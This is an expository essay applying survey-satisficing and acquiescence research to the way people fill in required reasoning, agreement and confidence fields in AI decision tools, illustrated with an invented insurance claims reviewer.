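# Survey satisficing as a model of how people answer required reasoning prompts in AI tools

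## Required reasoning prompts and the steps of answering a question

Some AI tools require users to enter a reason, a confidence rating or an approval before they can accept or reject a recommendation. A field that requires such an entry is a required reasoning prompt. Survey researchers have long studied a similar situation, in which people must answer questions they do not care to think about. One response is satisficing, which means giving an answer that is good enough to pass instead of working out the best answer. Its opposite, optimizing, means carrying out every step of answering with full care.

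In an invented case, an insurance reviewer sees 60 AI recommendations a day, each to pay or deny a claim. Before the next file opens, she must fill in four fields: agree or disagree, a reason from a list, her confidence from 1 to 7, and a written explanation. That makes 240 answers a day. If she works eight hours without a break, she has eight minutes for each recommendation, including the time to read the file.

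The benefits designers hope to get from such fields are easiest to see in education. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) studied a rule that made university students justify in writing each decision to accept or reject an AI suggestion about their drafts. They reason that when a writing assistant offers to apply a batch of suggestions all at once, accepting everything takes one click, while choosing among the suggestions means evaluating and acting on each one. Requiring a justification makes the quick click harder. This is a kind of cognitive forcing function, a design that makes users think or wait before they can act on AI output.

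The prompts are meant to do more than slow people down. Writing down a reason resembles self-explanation, a teaching technique in which learners put their reasoning into words and so notice gaps in it. A student who has to write why a suggestion suits her draft may find that it does not. Tao and colleagues want students to rely on AI selectively, accepting sound suggestions and refusing flawed ones, rather than simply to accept less. The practice has already spread beyond experiments. They cite a news report of instructors in Australia who require a "decision log", with 50 to 75 words of justification for each AI output.

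The designers included the reviewer's text box in the same hope. We have to guess at their reasons for her other three fields. The agree-or-disagree field presumably stops a recommendation from going through just because she said nothing. The list of reasons makes her give a ground for her decision and gives the insurer data it can count. The confidence rating might make her notice her own doubt, and might send uncertain decisions to a second reader. In every case, the benefit depends on her doing some thinking between reading the file and filling in the field.

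Perfunctory compliance is filling in a required prompt without doing the thinking it is meant to cause. Software cannot detect it by checking that the field is full, because two reviewers can enter the same four values for the same claim, one after six minutes with the file and the other after six seconds. Perfunctory compliance differs from overreliance, which is accepting AI output that is wrong. A reviewer can approve a sound recommendation without thinking, or think hard and still accept a bad one. An insurer therefore cannot measure how much reviewers think or how often they make mistakes by counting completed fields.

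### Four steps from question to answer

To identify which thinking people skip, we need an account of what answering a question fully involves. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divide it into four steps. A respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings from memory, uses them to form a judgment, and turns that judgment into one of the available responses. Tourangeau and Rasinski built the model for questions about attitudes, such as survey questions on abortion, but it applies fairly easily to a claims desk.

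Suppose the reviewer is handling a claim for a stained kitchen ceiling. The tool recommends denying it on the grounds that the leak was gradual and the policy covers only sudden leaks.

She first has to interpret the question. "Agree or disagree" is ambiguous because she might agree that the claim should fail but disagree with the stated ground. The confidence scale is even more ambiguous, since it could refer to her own decision or to the tool's reliability. In Tourangeau and Rasinski's account, this step also includes finding the part of memory that bears on the issue, which may happen automatically for a familiar subject but requires a search for an unfamiliar one.

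The next step is retrieval, in which she recalls the wording of the policy, a colleague's remark about slow leaks, and the last few ceiling claims she handled. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe this step as a kind of sampling that over-represents whatever comes to mind most easily, so a leak claim from this morning may count for more than guidance she read in the spring. Unlike most survey respondents, she also has documents in front of her, so she should search the plumber's report and the photographs as well as her memory.

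The third step, judgment, is sometimes trivial. If she remembers that this policy covers gradual leaks too, she has her answer without weighing any evidence. More often the evidence conflicts. Tourangeau and Rasinski borrow an account from the psychologist Norman Anderson in which a person rates each piece of evidence on a scale, gives it a weight, and combines the ratings by a rule such as averaging. On a scale from 0 ("certainly gradual") to 10 ("certainly sudden"), she might rate the plumber's report of a burst joint 8 and the old brown rings in the photographs 2. If she trusts the plumber twice as much as the photographs, her judgment is (2 × 8 + 1 × 2) / 3 = 6, so she leans slightly toward "sudden" and against the tool.

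Last, she has to fit that lean into the form. A 6 out of 10 becomes "disagree" because the field has no middle option. The list of reasons contains nothing like "the evidence conflicts", so she settles for "cause of loss misclassified". She enters her confidence as a 4 and writes a sentence about the burst joint in the text box. Tourangeau and Rasinski say that people also edit their answers in this final step, checking them against their earlier answers or against what others would approve of. If the reviewer denied a similar claim on Tuesday, or knows that her supervisor reads every disagreement, she may change "disagree" to "agree" before submitting the form. Because such editing can spoil a carefully considered answer, a bad entry doesn't prove that the reviewer was lazy.

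The reviewer could also fill in the same four fields in ten seconds. She clicks "agree", takes the first reason that fits, enters a 5 and types "agree with assessment". She interprets the questions only enough to recognise the form, skips retrieval and judgment, and fully carries out only the final step, giving an answer, because the software requires it. Survey researchers later distinguished weak satisficing, in which people carry out all the steps less thoroughly, from strong satisficing, in which they skip memory search and judgment. Tourangeau and Rasinski had already expected superficial answering in survey interviews, where interest is low and time is short. They cited persuasion research suggesting that uninvolved people may retrieve almost no beliefs about the issue and rely on cues in the immediate situation. On the reviewer's screen, the most prominent cue is the AI recommendation.

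### Satisficing, from playgrounds to questionnaires

Garg (2018), in *satisfice*, an entry in a word-of-the-day newsletter, dates the earliest documented use of "satisfice" to 1561, as a synonym of "satisfy". The modern sense comes from Herbert Simon, an American scholar of organizations who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics. By Garg's account, Simon coined it in 1956, apparently as a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing” (1933‐1947)*, traces the idea's first appearance to Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior* and notes that he adjusted the definition in the decades after.

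*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) criticises the "economic man" of economic theory, who is assumed to have very extensive knowledge of his circumstances, stable preferences, and the skill to calculate which action serves those preferences best. Simon had met officials who could not make decisions this way. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), describes a field study of 1934–5 in Milwaukee, where the school board and the public works department ran the city's recreational facilities together. The two heads seemed to agree on the aims of the programme, but they had different ideas of what a playground was for and quarrelled over how much to spend on maintenance and how much on play supervision. In textbook economics, they would have compared what an extra dollar bought in each, but nobody had a way to measure it.

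In the lecture, Simon says that when people cannot calculate the best choice, they search. They form an aspiration for how good an option should be, look at options as they turn up, and take the first that meets it. The aspiration rises where good options are plentiful and falls where they are scarce.

A little notation shows what follows from this. Let the options arrive in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, let v(x) be the value of an option to the chooser, and let a be the aspiration level. An optimizer inspects every option and takes the one with the highest v(x). A satisficer takes the first xᵢ for which v(xᵢ) ≥ a and never looks at the rest. Suppose three reasons on the reviewer's list have the values 6, 9 and 7, in that order. With a = 5 a satisficer takes the first, worth 6. Turn the list upside down and she takes the one worth 7. An optimizer takes the 9 both times. So does a satisficer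 who sets a at 8, because then only one option passes. Order matters, then, when the standard is low enough for several options to meet it. (The single scale of value is a convenience. Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, needs no common measure: an option satisfices if it meets the person's aspirations on every dimension that counts.)

Sensitivity to order made the idea useful to survey researchers. By the 1980s they had catalogued many response-order effects, in which an option's place in a list changes how often people choose it, but they had no theory of why these effects occurred or when to expect them. In 1987 the psychologist Jon Krosnick and the sociologist Duane Alwin offered one in *An evaluation of a cognitive theory of response-order effects in survey measurement*. They drew on several lines of psychology, and Simon's principle takes up only a short passage of their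 argument. They suggested that the early items in a list may set the standard for the later ones and may also get more thought, because the reader's mind is not yet crowded with thoughts about other items. They then added satisficing. A survey respondent loses essentially nothing by choosing an acceptable answer instead of the best one, while finding the best one in a long list can take real effort. Krosnick and Alwin therefore expected respondents to choose the first acceptable option, above all when the list is long and several options seem about equally suitable. They expected this less from people who like to think or find it easy.

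"Satisficing" changed meaning slightly between Simon's work and Krosnick and Alwin's. Simon's businessman settles for good enough because he cannot reach the best answer, "not because less is preferred to more but because there is no choice" (Simon, 1996). Krosnick and Alwin's respondent could often reach the best answer but settles for less to save effort. An insurance reviewer may be in either position, depending on the file. If the tool does not disclose how it classified the leak, she cannot fully explain why the classification is right or wrong, however hard she tries, but she can if the plumber's report is two clicks away. A prompt that demands more effort might help only in the second case.

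### Split-ballot experiments

Most of the survey evidence on satisficing comes from split-ballot experiments, in which researchers give random groups of respondents different versions of a question and compare the groups' answers. Because the groups are random, they should be alike in everything else, so researchers can attribute a difference in the answers to the difference in the questions. *Experiments for Evaluating Survey Questions* (Krosnick, 2010) uses a drug trial to explain why random assignment is needed. If patients could choose their own group, those with high cholesterol might mostly choose the drug, and the comparison would be misleading.

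Researchers can vary the question itself or the setting in which they ask it. Krosnick and Alwin's own test varied the question. In 1984, respondents to the General Social Survey, a recurring survey of American adults, saw a card listing thirteen qualities that a child might have, such as good manners, honesty and being a good student, and chose the three they thought most desirable. Two-thirds of the respondents saw the list in its standard order and one-third saw it reversed. After dropping people with incomplete answers, Krosnick and Alwin compared 905 respondents who saw the standard order with 446 who saw the reverse. They acknowledge that assignment was not purely random and that the people who saw the standard order were better educated, but they judged that this imbalance had more likely shrunk the effect of order than inflated it.

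An experiment by Tourangeau and Rasinski shows the other approach. They asked all respondents about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before Congress, and varied the earlier questions. One group answered a block of questions on inflation immediately before the question about the bill. Another answered the same inflation questions scattered through the questionnaire, and a third answered neutral questions instead. Tourangeau and Rasinski wanted to learn whether people who knew nothing about the bill would base their idea of it on the questions around it.

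The method is useful for required prompts because it needs no answer key. The insurer could use it without reopening any claims or knowing the right reason for denying the ceiling claim. It could assign files to reviewers at random and show half the reviewers the reason list in one order and half in the reverse order. An entry that describes the file should not depend on the order. If "documentation incomplete" turns up more often when it heads the list, then some of those entries reflect the order of the list rather than the file.

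However, the method compares groups, so it cannot show which person would have answered differently, and shifts in opposite directions cancel out. If 60 of 100 reviewers agree under one wording and 60 of another 100 agree under a second, the wording may make no difference, or changing it might move fifteen people one way and fifteen the other. Krosnick points out that researchers can still compare subgroups if they suspect who is affected, as Krosnick and Alwin did with education and vocabulary.

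Asking each person both versions creates new problems. Respondents may lose patience with a researcher who appears to ask the same thing twice, or may repeat their first answer to look consistent. They may also assume that the second question must mean something new, since in ordinary conversation nobody asks "How are you?" again after hearing "Fine". For these reasons, Krosnick strongly prefers giving each version to a separate group. The insurance reviewer's daily work has no such safeguard, since she answers the same four questions sixty times.

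### The question

These four fields closely resemble survey questions, so the way people answer tedious surveys may predict how they fill them in. "Agree or disagree" is a standard survey item, the reason list is a closed question, the confidence rating is a scale that repeats from file to file, and the text box is an open question. Survey respondents take different known shortcuts with each format. Researchers can check for the same shortcuts in each field, using what clinicians have entered when computer alerts required a reason and experiments with users of AI tools.

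It is much less certain that the reviewer's circumstances resemble a survey respondent's. Krosnick and Alwin's argument assumes that respondents lose nothing by giving a merely acceptable answer. The reviewer is doing paid work, her name is on the decision, and a careless "agree" can leave a family with a ruined ceiling and no money to repair it. That might make her more careful than any survey respondent. But she might also decide carefully and then rush through the four fields, if she regards them as paperwork that comes after the thinking is done.

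## The satisficing model and how well it has held up

Survey researchers treat careless answering as a matter of degree. In *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys*, Krosnick (1991) distinguished weak from strong satisficing and proposed that three conditions make both more likely.

### Weak and strong satisficing

*Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999) describes a continuum from optimizing to strong satisficing, with many degrees of weak satisficing in between. A weak satisficer still carries out all four steps of answering, but she thinks less about what the question means, searches her memory less fully, combines what she finds carelessly and chooses an option that only roughly fits. A strong satisficer skips memory search and judgment, and looks to the wording for an easy answer that she could defend if asked. If the wording suggests none,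 she may pick arbitrarily.

On the ceiling claim, a weak satisficer might read a few lines of the plumber's report and stop before the part about the burst joint, while a strong satisficer would not open the report.

Krosnick listed six behaviours that satisficing can produce and divided them into weak and strong forms, as Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues (2019) describe in *Satisficing in Surveys*. Weak satisficing leads people to choose the first acceptable option and to agree with statements (acquiescence). Strong satisficing leads them to rate everything alike (straightlining), say "don't know" instead of giving an opinion, favour keeping things as they are when asked about a policy change, and answer at random.

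This division makes some sense, because a person who stops at the first acceptable option must have judged at least that option, while someone can enter a 5 for confidence on every file without judging anything. But the same behaviour can come from different amounts of thought. A person might answer "agree" after a half-hearted search for reasons to agree, or without looking for any.

### Difficulty, ability and motivation

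Krosnick expects more satisficing when the task is harder, when the respondent is less able, and when she is less motivated to optimize.

A question is more difficult if its wording is obscure, if it requires recalling and combining a lot of information, if the interviewer reads fast, or if something distracts the respondent. The insurance tool adds difficulty when it doesn't show how it classified the leak, or leaves unclear whose confidence the 1-to-7 scale measures. The insurer could reduce difficulty by showing the plumber's report next to the fields.

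Ability includes general skill at complex thinking, practice at thinking about the topic, and having judgments ready. Researchers running an attitude survey want ready-made opinions, but these can be a problem in claims review. A reviewer who decided years ago that brown rings mean a slow leak can answer quickly and sincerely without looking properly at the ceiling in the current claim.

Motivation depends on whether a person enjoys thinking (psychologists call this need for cognition), whether the topic matters to her, whether she expects her answers to have useful consequences, how tired she is, and how the interviewer behaves. Some people have little motivation from the start. Krosnick mentions those who agree to a survey almost automatically, and students fulfilling a course requirement. Others want to help but feel they have done so after a few questions. The insurance reviewer, who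 owes her employer 240 entries a day, may be like the students, especially if she has never heard of anyone reading the entries.

Krosnick combined the three conditions in a formula:

p(satisficing) = a₁ × difficulty / (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

Suppose the weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ are all 1. At nine in the morning the reviewer opens a file with a difficulty of 4. Her ability is 5 and her motivation is 4, so the ratio is 4 / (5 × 4) = 0.2. By four in the afternoon her motivation has halved to 2, and the ratio for an equally hard file doubles to 4 / (5 × 2) = 0.4.

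Suppose that late in the day she gets a commercial flood claim of a kind she has never handled, so that difficulty is 8 and her ability only 2. The ratio becomes 8 / (2 × 2) = 2, which is too high to be a probability, and it would rise without limit as ability or motivation approached zero. The formula can therefore rank situations, with the morning file the safest and the flood claim the riskiest, but a ratio of 0.4 does not mean that she will satisfice on 40 per cent of her afternoon files. The ratio could instead be read as odds, which can take any positive value. Odds of 0.2, 0.4 and 2 correspond to probabilities of about 17, 29 and 67 per cent, but halving motivation would then no longer double the probability.

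The weights also cannot make motivation matter more than ability. The formula only multiplies and divides, so they combine into a single number, a₁ / (a₂ × a₃), which scales every ratio equally. Halving either motivation or ability doubles the ratio, whatever the weights are.

In the formula, the conditions amplify each other. With ability at 5, halving motivation from 4 to 2 adds 0.2 to the ratio for a file of difficulty 4, and 0.4 for a file of difficulty 8. Fatigue should therefore increase satisficing most on hard files. If the effects of the conditions were additive, fatigue would increase satisficing equally on every file. Krosnick thought an additive relationship was possible but less likely.

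The conditions may also influence one another, which the formula leaves out. *Far From Ordinary Questions*, a presidential address printed in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, remarked that researchers had paid little attention to how difficult tasks affect respondents' motivation. If a file that is twice as hard also halves the reviewer's motivation, the ratio quadruples. A researcher who varied only the difficulty might then attribute the whole increase to it.

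### What 141 studies found

Roberts and colleagues checked how the theory had fared by reviewing English-language journal articles from 1987 to 2015 that drew on satisficing and compared answer quality between groups. From 1,526 records they kept 141 articles, about two-thirds of which reported split-ballot experiments.

Difficulty had a significant main effect in 58 of the 78 studies that examined it, meaning that it made a difference on average across the other conditions. Motivation had one in 39 of 57 studies, and ability in 39 of 64. Of the 141 articles, 32 found no significant main effect.

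These totals somewhat overstate the support for the theory, because they include effects in the wrong direction. Roberts and colleagues also warn that journals may have left null results unpublished. It was also not always clear what a study had measured. Two members of the team who independently coded the same articles agreed on whether a study had examined motivation only 67 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for ability. Many of the original researchers had compared, for example, web and telephone surveys and only implied that one was harder than the other.

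A count by behaviour is more informative, since it separates significant effects in the predicted direction from effects in the opposite one.

| Behaviour | Articles | Found an effect for the theory | Found an effect against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response-order effects | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| "Don't know" answers | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| Acquiescence | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| Straightlining | 37 | 15 | 12 |
| Skipped questions | 34 | 18 | 12 |
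| Choosing the middle option | 25 | 9 | 2 |

The last two columns do not add up to the number of articles, partly because some articles reported no significant effect. If difficulty, ability and motivation were unrelated to a behaviour, the significant results should split about evenly between the two directions by chance. The results for acquiescence and straightlining are close to an even split. For response order and "don't know", the results supported the theory at least three times as often as they contradicted it.

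The satisficing model is therefore a better guide to the insurance reviewer's list of reasons than to her agree-or-disagree field or her row of confidence ratings. Roberts and colleagues suggest that people and cultures differ in how readily they agree, for reasons unrelated to ability or motivation. They add that researchers measured the same behaviour in different ways, which may explain some of the conflicting findings.

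There is less evidence that the conditions amplify each other. Only 64 articles examined more than one condition, and 32 of these reported a significant interaction, in which the effect of one condition depends on another. Roberts and colleagues regard this as a possible challenge to the theory, though they note that authors may have tested for interactions and not reported nonsignificant results.

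The method of analysis also affects whether an interaction appears. Researchers often study yes-or-no outcomes with logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds. If the formula gives the odds, their logarithm is a constant plus log difficulty, minus log ability, minus log motivation. Because these terms are added rather than multiplied, a researcher who entered the conditions as logarithms would find no interaction even if the formula were exactly right. A missing interaction is therefore weaker evidence against the formula than it looks.

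Some early tests failed to show the predicted effect of motivation, although motivation scored fairly well in the review. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, examined how much Americans varied their ratings of thirteen qualities in children. People with more education varied their ratings more (a correlation of 0.25), as one would expect if ability matters. Krosnick and Alwin also expected parents to take more care than people without children, because the topic should mean more to them, but found no significant difference. Krosnick later described a similarly disappointing result from 1988, when he and Howard Schuman found that response-order effects were no stronger among people who considered the topic less important.

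*Does exposure to political content drive survey satisficing?*, from the polling firm YouGov, gives only slightly more support to the idea that interest in a topic reduces satisficing. The researchers tested whether political questions make respondents satisfice more and whether an interest in politics protects against this. Interest made a significant difference only to speeding (answering very fast), and that difference was at most 0.7 percentage points for each step on a four-point scale of interest.

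Perhaps interest in a topic is a poor measure of willingness to work at a question about it. For example, a father can love his children and still find a list of thirteen virtues tedious.

### Inferring satisficing from the answers

Researchers usually infer satisficing from a person's answers, such as agreeing or picking the first option, rather than observing it directly. If they then use satisficing to explain those same answers, their reasoning is circular. Krosnick and Alwin acknowledged early on that they had no clear-cut way to tell whether a respondent was satisficing. They assumed that people who make less effort vary their ratings less, while granting that some of the variation reflects real preferences. A mother who sincerely considers all thirteen qualities extremely important gets the same score as one who gives that rating thirteen times just to finish the interview.

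The way researchers treat failed predictions makes this worse. Roberts and colleagues noticed that when results were negative or inconclusive, researchers tended to conclude that participants had not satisficed, rather than that the theory was wrong or incomplete. If every null result is interpreted this way, none can count against the theory. Roberts and colleagues also found little interest in falsifying the theory and few attempts to compare it with rivals.

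The objection is serious, but the theory can still be tested. An experimenter can make a task harder for a random half of respondents and predict larger response-order effects in that half. Such predictions can fail, and significant results for acquiescence and straightlining have contradicted the theory nearly as often as they have supported it. The experimenter still does not see the mental process between the harder task and the changed answers. This is a bigger problem in studies that compare existing groups. Less educated people might agree more because they take shortcuts, or because they want to say what the interviewer seems to expect. Krosnick and Alwin themselves mentioned the second possibility.

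To avoid this circularity, researchers need a measure of effort that does not come from the answer. A few have asked respondents how hard they tried or have used attention checks, survey items that show whether someone read the instructions. An AI tool could provide another measure by recording whether the reviewer opened the plumber's report before she clicked. She might open the report without reading it, but if she never opened it, she cannot have considered what the plumber wrote.

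### Choice or automatic response

People might satisfice because they decide that a question is not worth the effort, or they might do it without noticing. In Krosnick's account, respondents lower their standards and shift to an easier strategy, which sounds like a decision. Roberts and colleagues contrast this with the research on judgment popularised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which shortcuts arise from the interplay of effortful thinking and fast, largely automatic thinking. A rival account treats the whole behaviour as mindlessness. Very few of the 141 articles discussed what triggers satisficing or how far people control it.

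Some evidence does suggest that people take shortcuts by choice. Surveys often include questions where one answer triggers several follow-up questions. Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2023), in *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time*, review studies suggesting that experienced respondents learn this and misreport strategically to avoid the extra questions, for example by reporting fewer people in their household. That would be hard to do absent-mindedly, although other studies found no change in such misreporting over time. If clicking "disagree" opened an extra text box on the insurance screen, reviewers might well learn to click "agree" to avoid it.

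However, Krosnick's own explanation of response-order effects includes an involuntary tendency. He thinks that people considering an option tend to look for reasons in its favour, so almost any reasonable option seems acceptable if they reach it early enough. A reviewer might therefore decide to stop reading the list without knowing why the first reason looked so good. The insurer could then persuade her to read further by showing her that someone uses the entries, but the first reason would still have its advantage unless the insurer also changed the list.

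### Whether the same people satisfice each time

An insurer that finds careless entries may want to identify and retrain the careless reviewers. This makes sense only if satisficing is a fairly stable habit of particular people. Survey researchers have studied whether it is by repeating the same questions over time and by comparing groups across different surveys.

Kraemer and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on a German online panel between October 2020 and December 2021. Some people answered the same six questions in each of six waves, while a control group answered them only in the last. In every wave, the researchers randomly assigned each person one of two versions of each question, and they measured satisficing by the difference in answers between the versions. In the first wave, 78 per cent said that the state should be responsible for housing when that option came first and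 50 per cent when it came last, a gap of 28 percentage points. In the later waves the gap was between 14 and 21 points. Only one of those gaps was significantly smaller than the first, and across the six questions the gaps neither rose nor fell overall.

They had expected repetition to change satisficing, though not in a particular direction. It could bore people, which would increase satisficing, or make the questions easier, which would reduce it. Finding no change counts against both expectations, unless the effects of boredom and practice cancelled out. This is the same difficulty with null results, because a theory that allows opposite effects can accommodate almost any result.

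Kraemer and colleagues also found that education, scores on a short reasoning test and need for cognition did not alter the effect of answering the same questions again. These traits could still affect how much people satisfice in the first place.

Moreover, a steady gap across a group doesn't show whether the same people were careless each time. The housing question produced a gap of 18 points in the second wave and 17 in the fifth, but different people might have been responsible for each. Earlier panel studies leave similar doubts. Kraemer and colleagues report that one found no significant change in acquiescence among the same respondents over four years. One study of straightlining found that it increased among experienced respondents, but another found no such effect.

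*Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?* compared age and education groups on six satisficing behaviours, including acquiescence, straightlining and choosing options early in the list, using ten surveys of the LISS panel, a panel of Dutch households. No group showed any of these behaviours consistently across the surveys, and often a group did more of something in one survey and less of it in another. One recurring pattern was the opposite of what the theory predicts, with highly educated respondents choosing early options relatively often and less educated respondents relatively rarely. An early option can be the true answer, so this need not mean that educated people were careless.

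The surveys differed far more than the age groups in the paper's appendix did. Among respondents aged 65 to 74, the proportion for straightlining was 0.02 in one survey and 0.36 in another. The gap between this group and people aged 75 or older was largest in the latter survey, where the older group's proportion was 0.25. The researchers concluded that the characteristics of a survey and its questions may largely determine how people answer, and they advised against adapting surveys to age or education as a general rule.

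They deliberately compared categories of people rather than tracking individuals, so their averages could include someone who satisfices in every survey without showing it. The insurer is better placed to look for such a person. If its software reversed the list of reasons on a random half of the files, each reviewer, at 60 files a day, would complete about 600 files in each order in twenty working days. The insurer could then estimate how much the order changes each reviewer's answers and check whether it affects the same reviewers the following month.

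## Agreeing by default

Of the insurance reviewer's four fields, the agree-or-disagree field is the quickest to complete because it takes only one click on "agree". Acquiescence means agreeing with a statement whatever it says, but people also agree with statements because they are true, so a researcher measuring acquiescence has to separate the two kinds of agreement.

### Looking for a reason to agree

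*Question and Questionnaire Design* (Krosnick and Presser, 2009) explains acquiescence partly by people's tendency to look for reasons in favour of an answer, which Krosnick also used to explain response-order effects. After finding a reason to agree, an optimizer also looks for reasons to disagree, while a weak satisficer stops and agrees.

Suppose the tool displays the statement that the ceiling claim should be denied because the leak was gradual. The reviewer looks for signs of a slow leak, sees the brown rings in the photographs and clicks "agree". If the statement had been that the claim should be paid because the leak was sudden, she would have looked for signs of that, found the burst joint in the plumber's report and clicked "agree", again with real evidence for her answer.

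Agreeing by default has other explanations. Agreeing is polite, since disagreement usually calls for an excuse in conversation. Respondents may defer to an interviewer of higher status, assuming she has reason to believe what she reads out. The habit may also come from a person's character or culture and have little to do with effort.

These explanations can all be partly right, but they lead to different predictions for a claims desk. Politeness should matter less there, because reviewers are answering a form rather than a person, unless a supervisor reads the entries. Deference might matter more if the reviewer thinks the tool has seen more leaks than she has. If character is the cause, the same reviewers should agree too readily every month, on easy and hard files alike. If satisficing is the cause, reviewers should agree more often on hard files and late in the day.

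Krosnick and Presser report that acquiescence is more common among people with less education and people who do not enjoy thinking, on difficult questions, and towards the end of long questionnaires. These patterns all fit satisficing. Acquiescence is also more common by telephone than face to face, which the politeness account does not easily explain, since it is presumably harder to contradict someone in person. However, deference could also explain the finding on education, and the studies that Roberts and colleagues reviewed gave only mixed support to the satisficing account of acquiescence.

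### Three measurements

Researchers can measure acquiescence with a split-ballot experiment, in which some respondents see "the leak was gradual" and others see the opposite statement, "the leak was sudden". If nobody acquiesces and the statements are true opposites, the proportion who agree with the first should equal the proportion who disagree with the second. Krosnick and Presser report that, across ten studies, an average of 52 per cent agreed with a statement while only 42 per cent disagreed with its opposite.

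That ten-point gap counts acquiescence twice, because acquiescence raises the first figure and lowers the second. If it moves both by the same amount, true support is halfway between them, at 47 per cent, and the original statement inflates it by five points.

Researchers can also give both statements to the same people and count contradictions. In seven studies an average of 22 per cent agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10 per cent rejected both. Someone who answers at random should produce the two contradictions equally often, so the excess of 12 points is the part that suggests acquiescence. (Some contradictions are sincere. A pipe can drip for a month and then burst.)

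The designs differ but estimate the same quantity. People who agree with a statement either hold that view consistently or agree with everything. People who disagree with its opposite either hold the same view consistently or reject everything. Subtracting the second group from the first cancels out the consistent people and leaves those who agree with everything minus those who reject everything. It is therefore reassuring that the ten-point and 12-point averages, which come from different sets of studies, are close.

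The remaining method compares an agree-disagree question with a forced choice between two stated views. Across eight studies, the share of people who agreed with a statement was 14 points higher than the share who picked the same view when the opposing view was also offered. This is well above the five points of inflation calculated above. The studies may have used questions that invite more acquiescence. But naming the opposing view can also change minds, because someone who had not thought of a sudden leak may find the idea convincing once she reads it. If so, agreeing by habit accounts for only part of the 14 points, and the rest comes from other effects of presenting only one view.

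### Newer estimates and a coding error

Hill and Roberts's *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2025) corrects their 2023 article of the same title. For the original article, they took questions about political rumours and facts from other researchers' surveys and wrote an opposite version of each. For example, some respondents judged the statement that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others the statement that he had not. On 52 of the 53 questions, asked in the United States and China, a larger share of respondents endorsed the belief when that meant agreeing with the statement. In the most striking American case, 64 per cent accepted that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new Clinton emails, but only 22 per cent rejected the statement that he had not. Paying people for correct answers did not remove the effect.

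Hill and Roberts first reported more acquiescence among less educated people, as older research would suggest, but the correction reversed this finding. The survey company had coded the education of 14 respondents as −3105, and the original analysis treated this as a real value on an eight-category scale. Without those 14 respondents, acquiescence was highest among people with postgraduate degrees.

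Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, who had found the error, suspected that some of these postgraduates were fictitious (*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, 2026). People who lie to a survey company about their qualifications may well click through its questions too. In August 2025 they repeated the experiment with 2,193 people on the original platform and 3,036 on a better panel, where they could check reported education against the company's records. The gap between the two wordings, about 15 points in the original data, was 12 points in the repeat on the same platform, where postgraduates again acquiesced most. On the better panel, the gap was 5 points and was unrelated to education.

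They also tested whether educated people half-remember old news stories and defer to the researchers on the details. If so, the pattern should have faded for recent, famous stories, but on the original platform it did not. A claim about pets being eaten in Springfield, Ohio, which circulated widely during the 2024 election campaign, still produced a gap of nearly 25 points, though only among self-described postgraduates.

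Their data also allow a test of satisficing that uses a separate measure of attention. Respondents read a short passage about a local policy and answered three questions on it. For a person of average education on the original platform, the published estimates imply a gap of about 17 points among those who got all three questions wrong and 9 points among those who got all three right, so inattentive people did acquiesce more there. On the better panel, the corresponding gaps were about 9 and 5 points, but people with a mixed score had the smallest gap, at about 2 points. This does not fit the steady decline one would expect as scores rise, although only 282 people on that panel got every question wrong.

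The 5-point gap is half the older average of ten, and it seems more relevant to people who are who they claim to be, but it comes from true-or-false questions about election news. An insurer's reviewers fit that description, but on a hard file at the end of the day they may be no more attentive than the respondents who failed the check.

### Reversed statements and named decisions

A common remedy in questionnaires is to reverse half the statements. Suppose an insurer measures trust in its tool with ten statements, five favourable and five unfavourable, and gives one point for each trusting answer. A reviewer who agrees with everything scores 5. She would have scored 10 if all the statements were favourable, so reversal removes the inflation. But a score of 5 indicates moderate trust, and she has given no evidence of that. Krosnick and Presser object that reversal moves people who acquiesce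 to the middle of the scale, where they may not belong.

Good reversals are also hard to write. A reader can miss the "not" in "the leak was not gradual", and "the leak was sudden" may mean something slightly different. Acquiescence cancels out only if it is equally strong for both versions, which Hill and Roberts had to assume in their statistical correction.

Reversal would be an even worse way to decide claims. If the insurer worded half its recommendations as "this claim should be denied" and half as "this claim should be paid", its monthly totals might be about right, but whether a particular family got its ceiling repaired would depend partly on which wording its file happened to get.

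An item-specific question, by contrast, offers answers that describe the matter itself. It asks whether the leak was gradual or sudden, instead of whether the reviewer agrees that it was gradual. She has no statement to agree with, and she sees both possibilities before she starts looking, so the first evidence she finds could support either. She also skips a step, since an agree-disagree question requires her to form a view and then work out how it relates to the statement. If she disagrees that the plumber's report is "adequate", she may think it is poor or excellent.

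Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) observed in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* that researchers had documented acquiescence for over five decades but had seldom checked whether item-specific questions do better. Their comparison favoured the item-specific format. Cruz and colleagues likewise prefer a format that shows both versions of a belief and asks which is more likely to be true. It comes from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey.

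The advantage may not extend to every measure of quality. Lelkes and Weiss (2015), in *Much ado about acquiescence*, treated it as an open question whether the rewritten questions are more valid and reliable. According to *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity*, agree-disagree questions can inflate agreement, but the evidence is less clear on whether acquiescence distorts how the answers relate to other things they should predict. Some inflation may be acceptable to a researcher studying those relationships, but it isn't to an insurer, because each extra "agree" settles a claim.

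The model predicts that the reviewer will agree with the tool more often than she would choose the same outcome from "deny" and "pay". The insurer could test this by showing the tool's recommendation on every file and randomly assigning half the files "agree" and "disagree" buttons and the other half "deny" and "pay" buttons. If the 14-point average from surveys carried over, she would follow the tool on about eight more of her 60 daily claims with the "agree" and "disagree" buttons. If she already followed it on 95 per cent of files with the "deny" and "pay" buttons, the increase could be at most five points.
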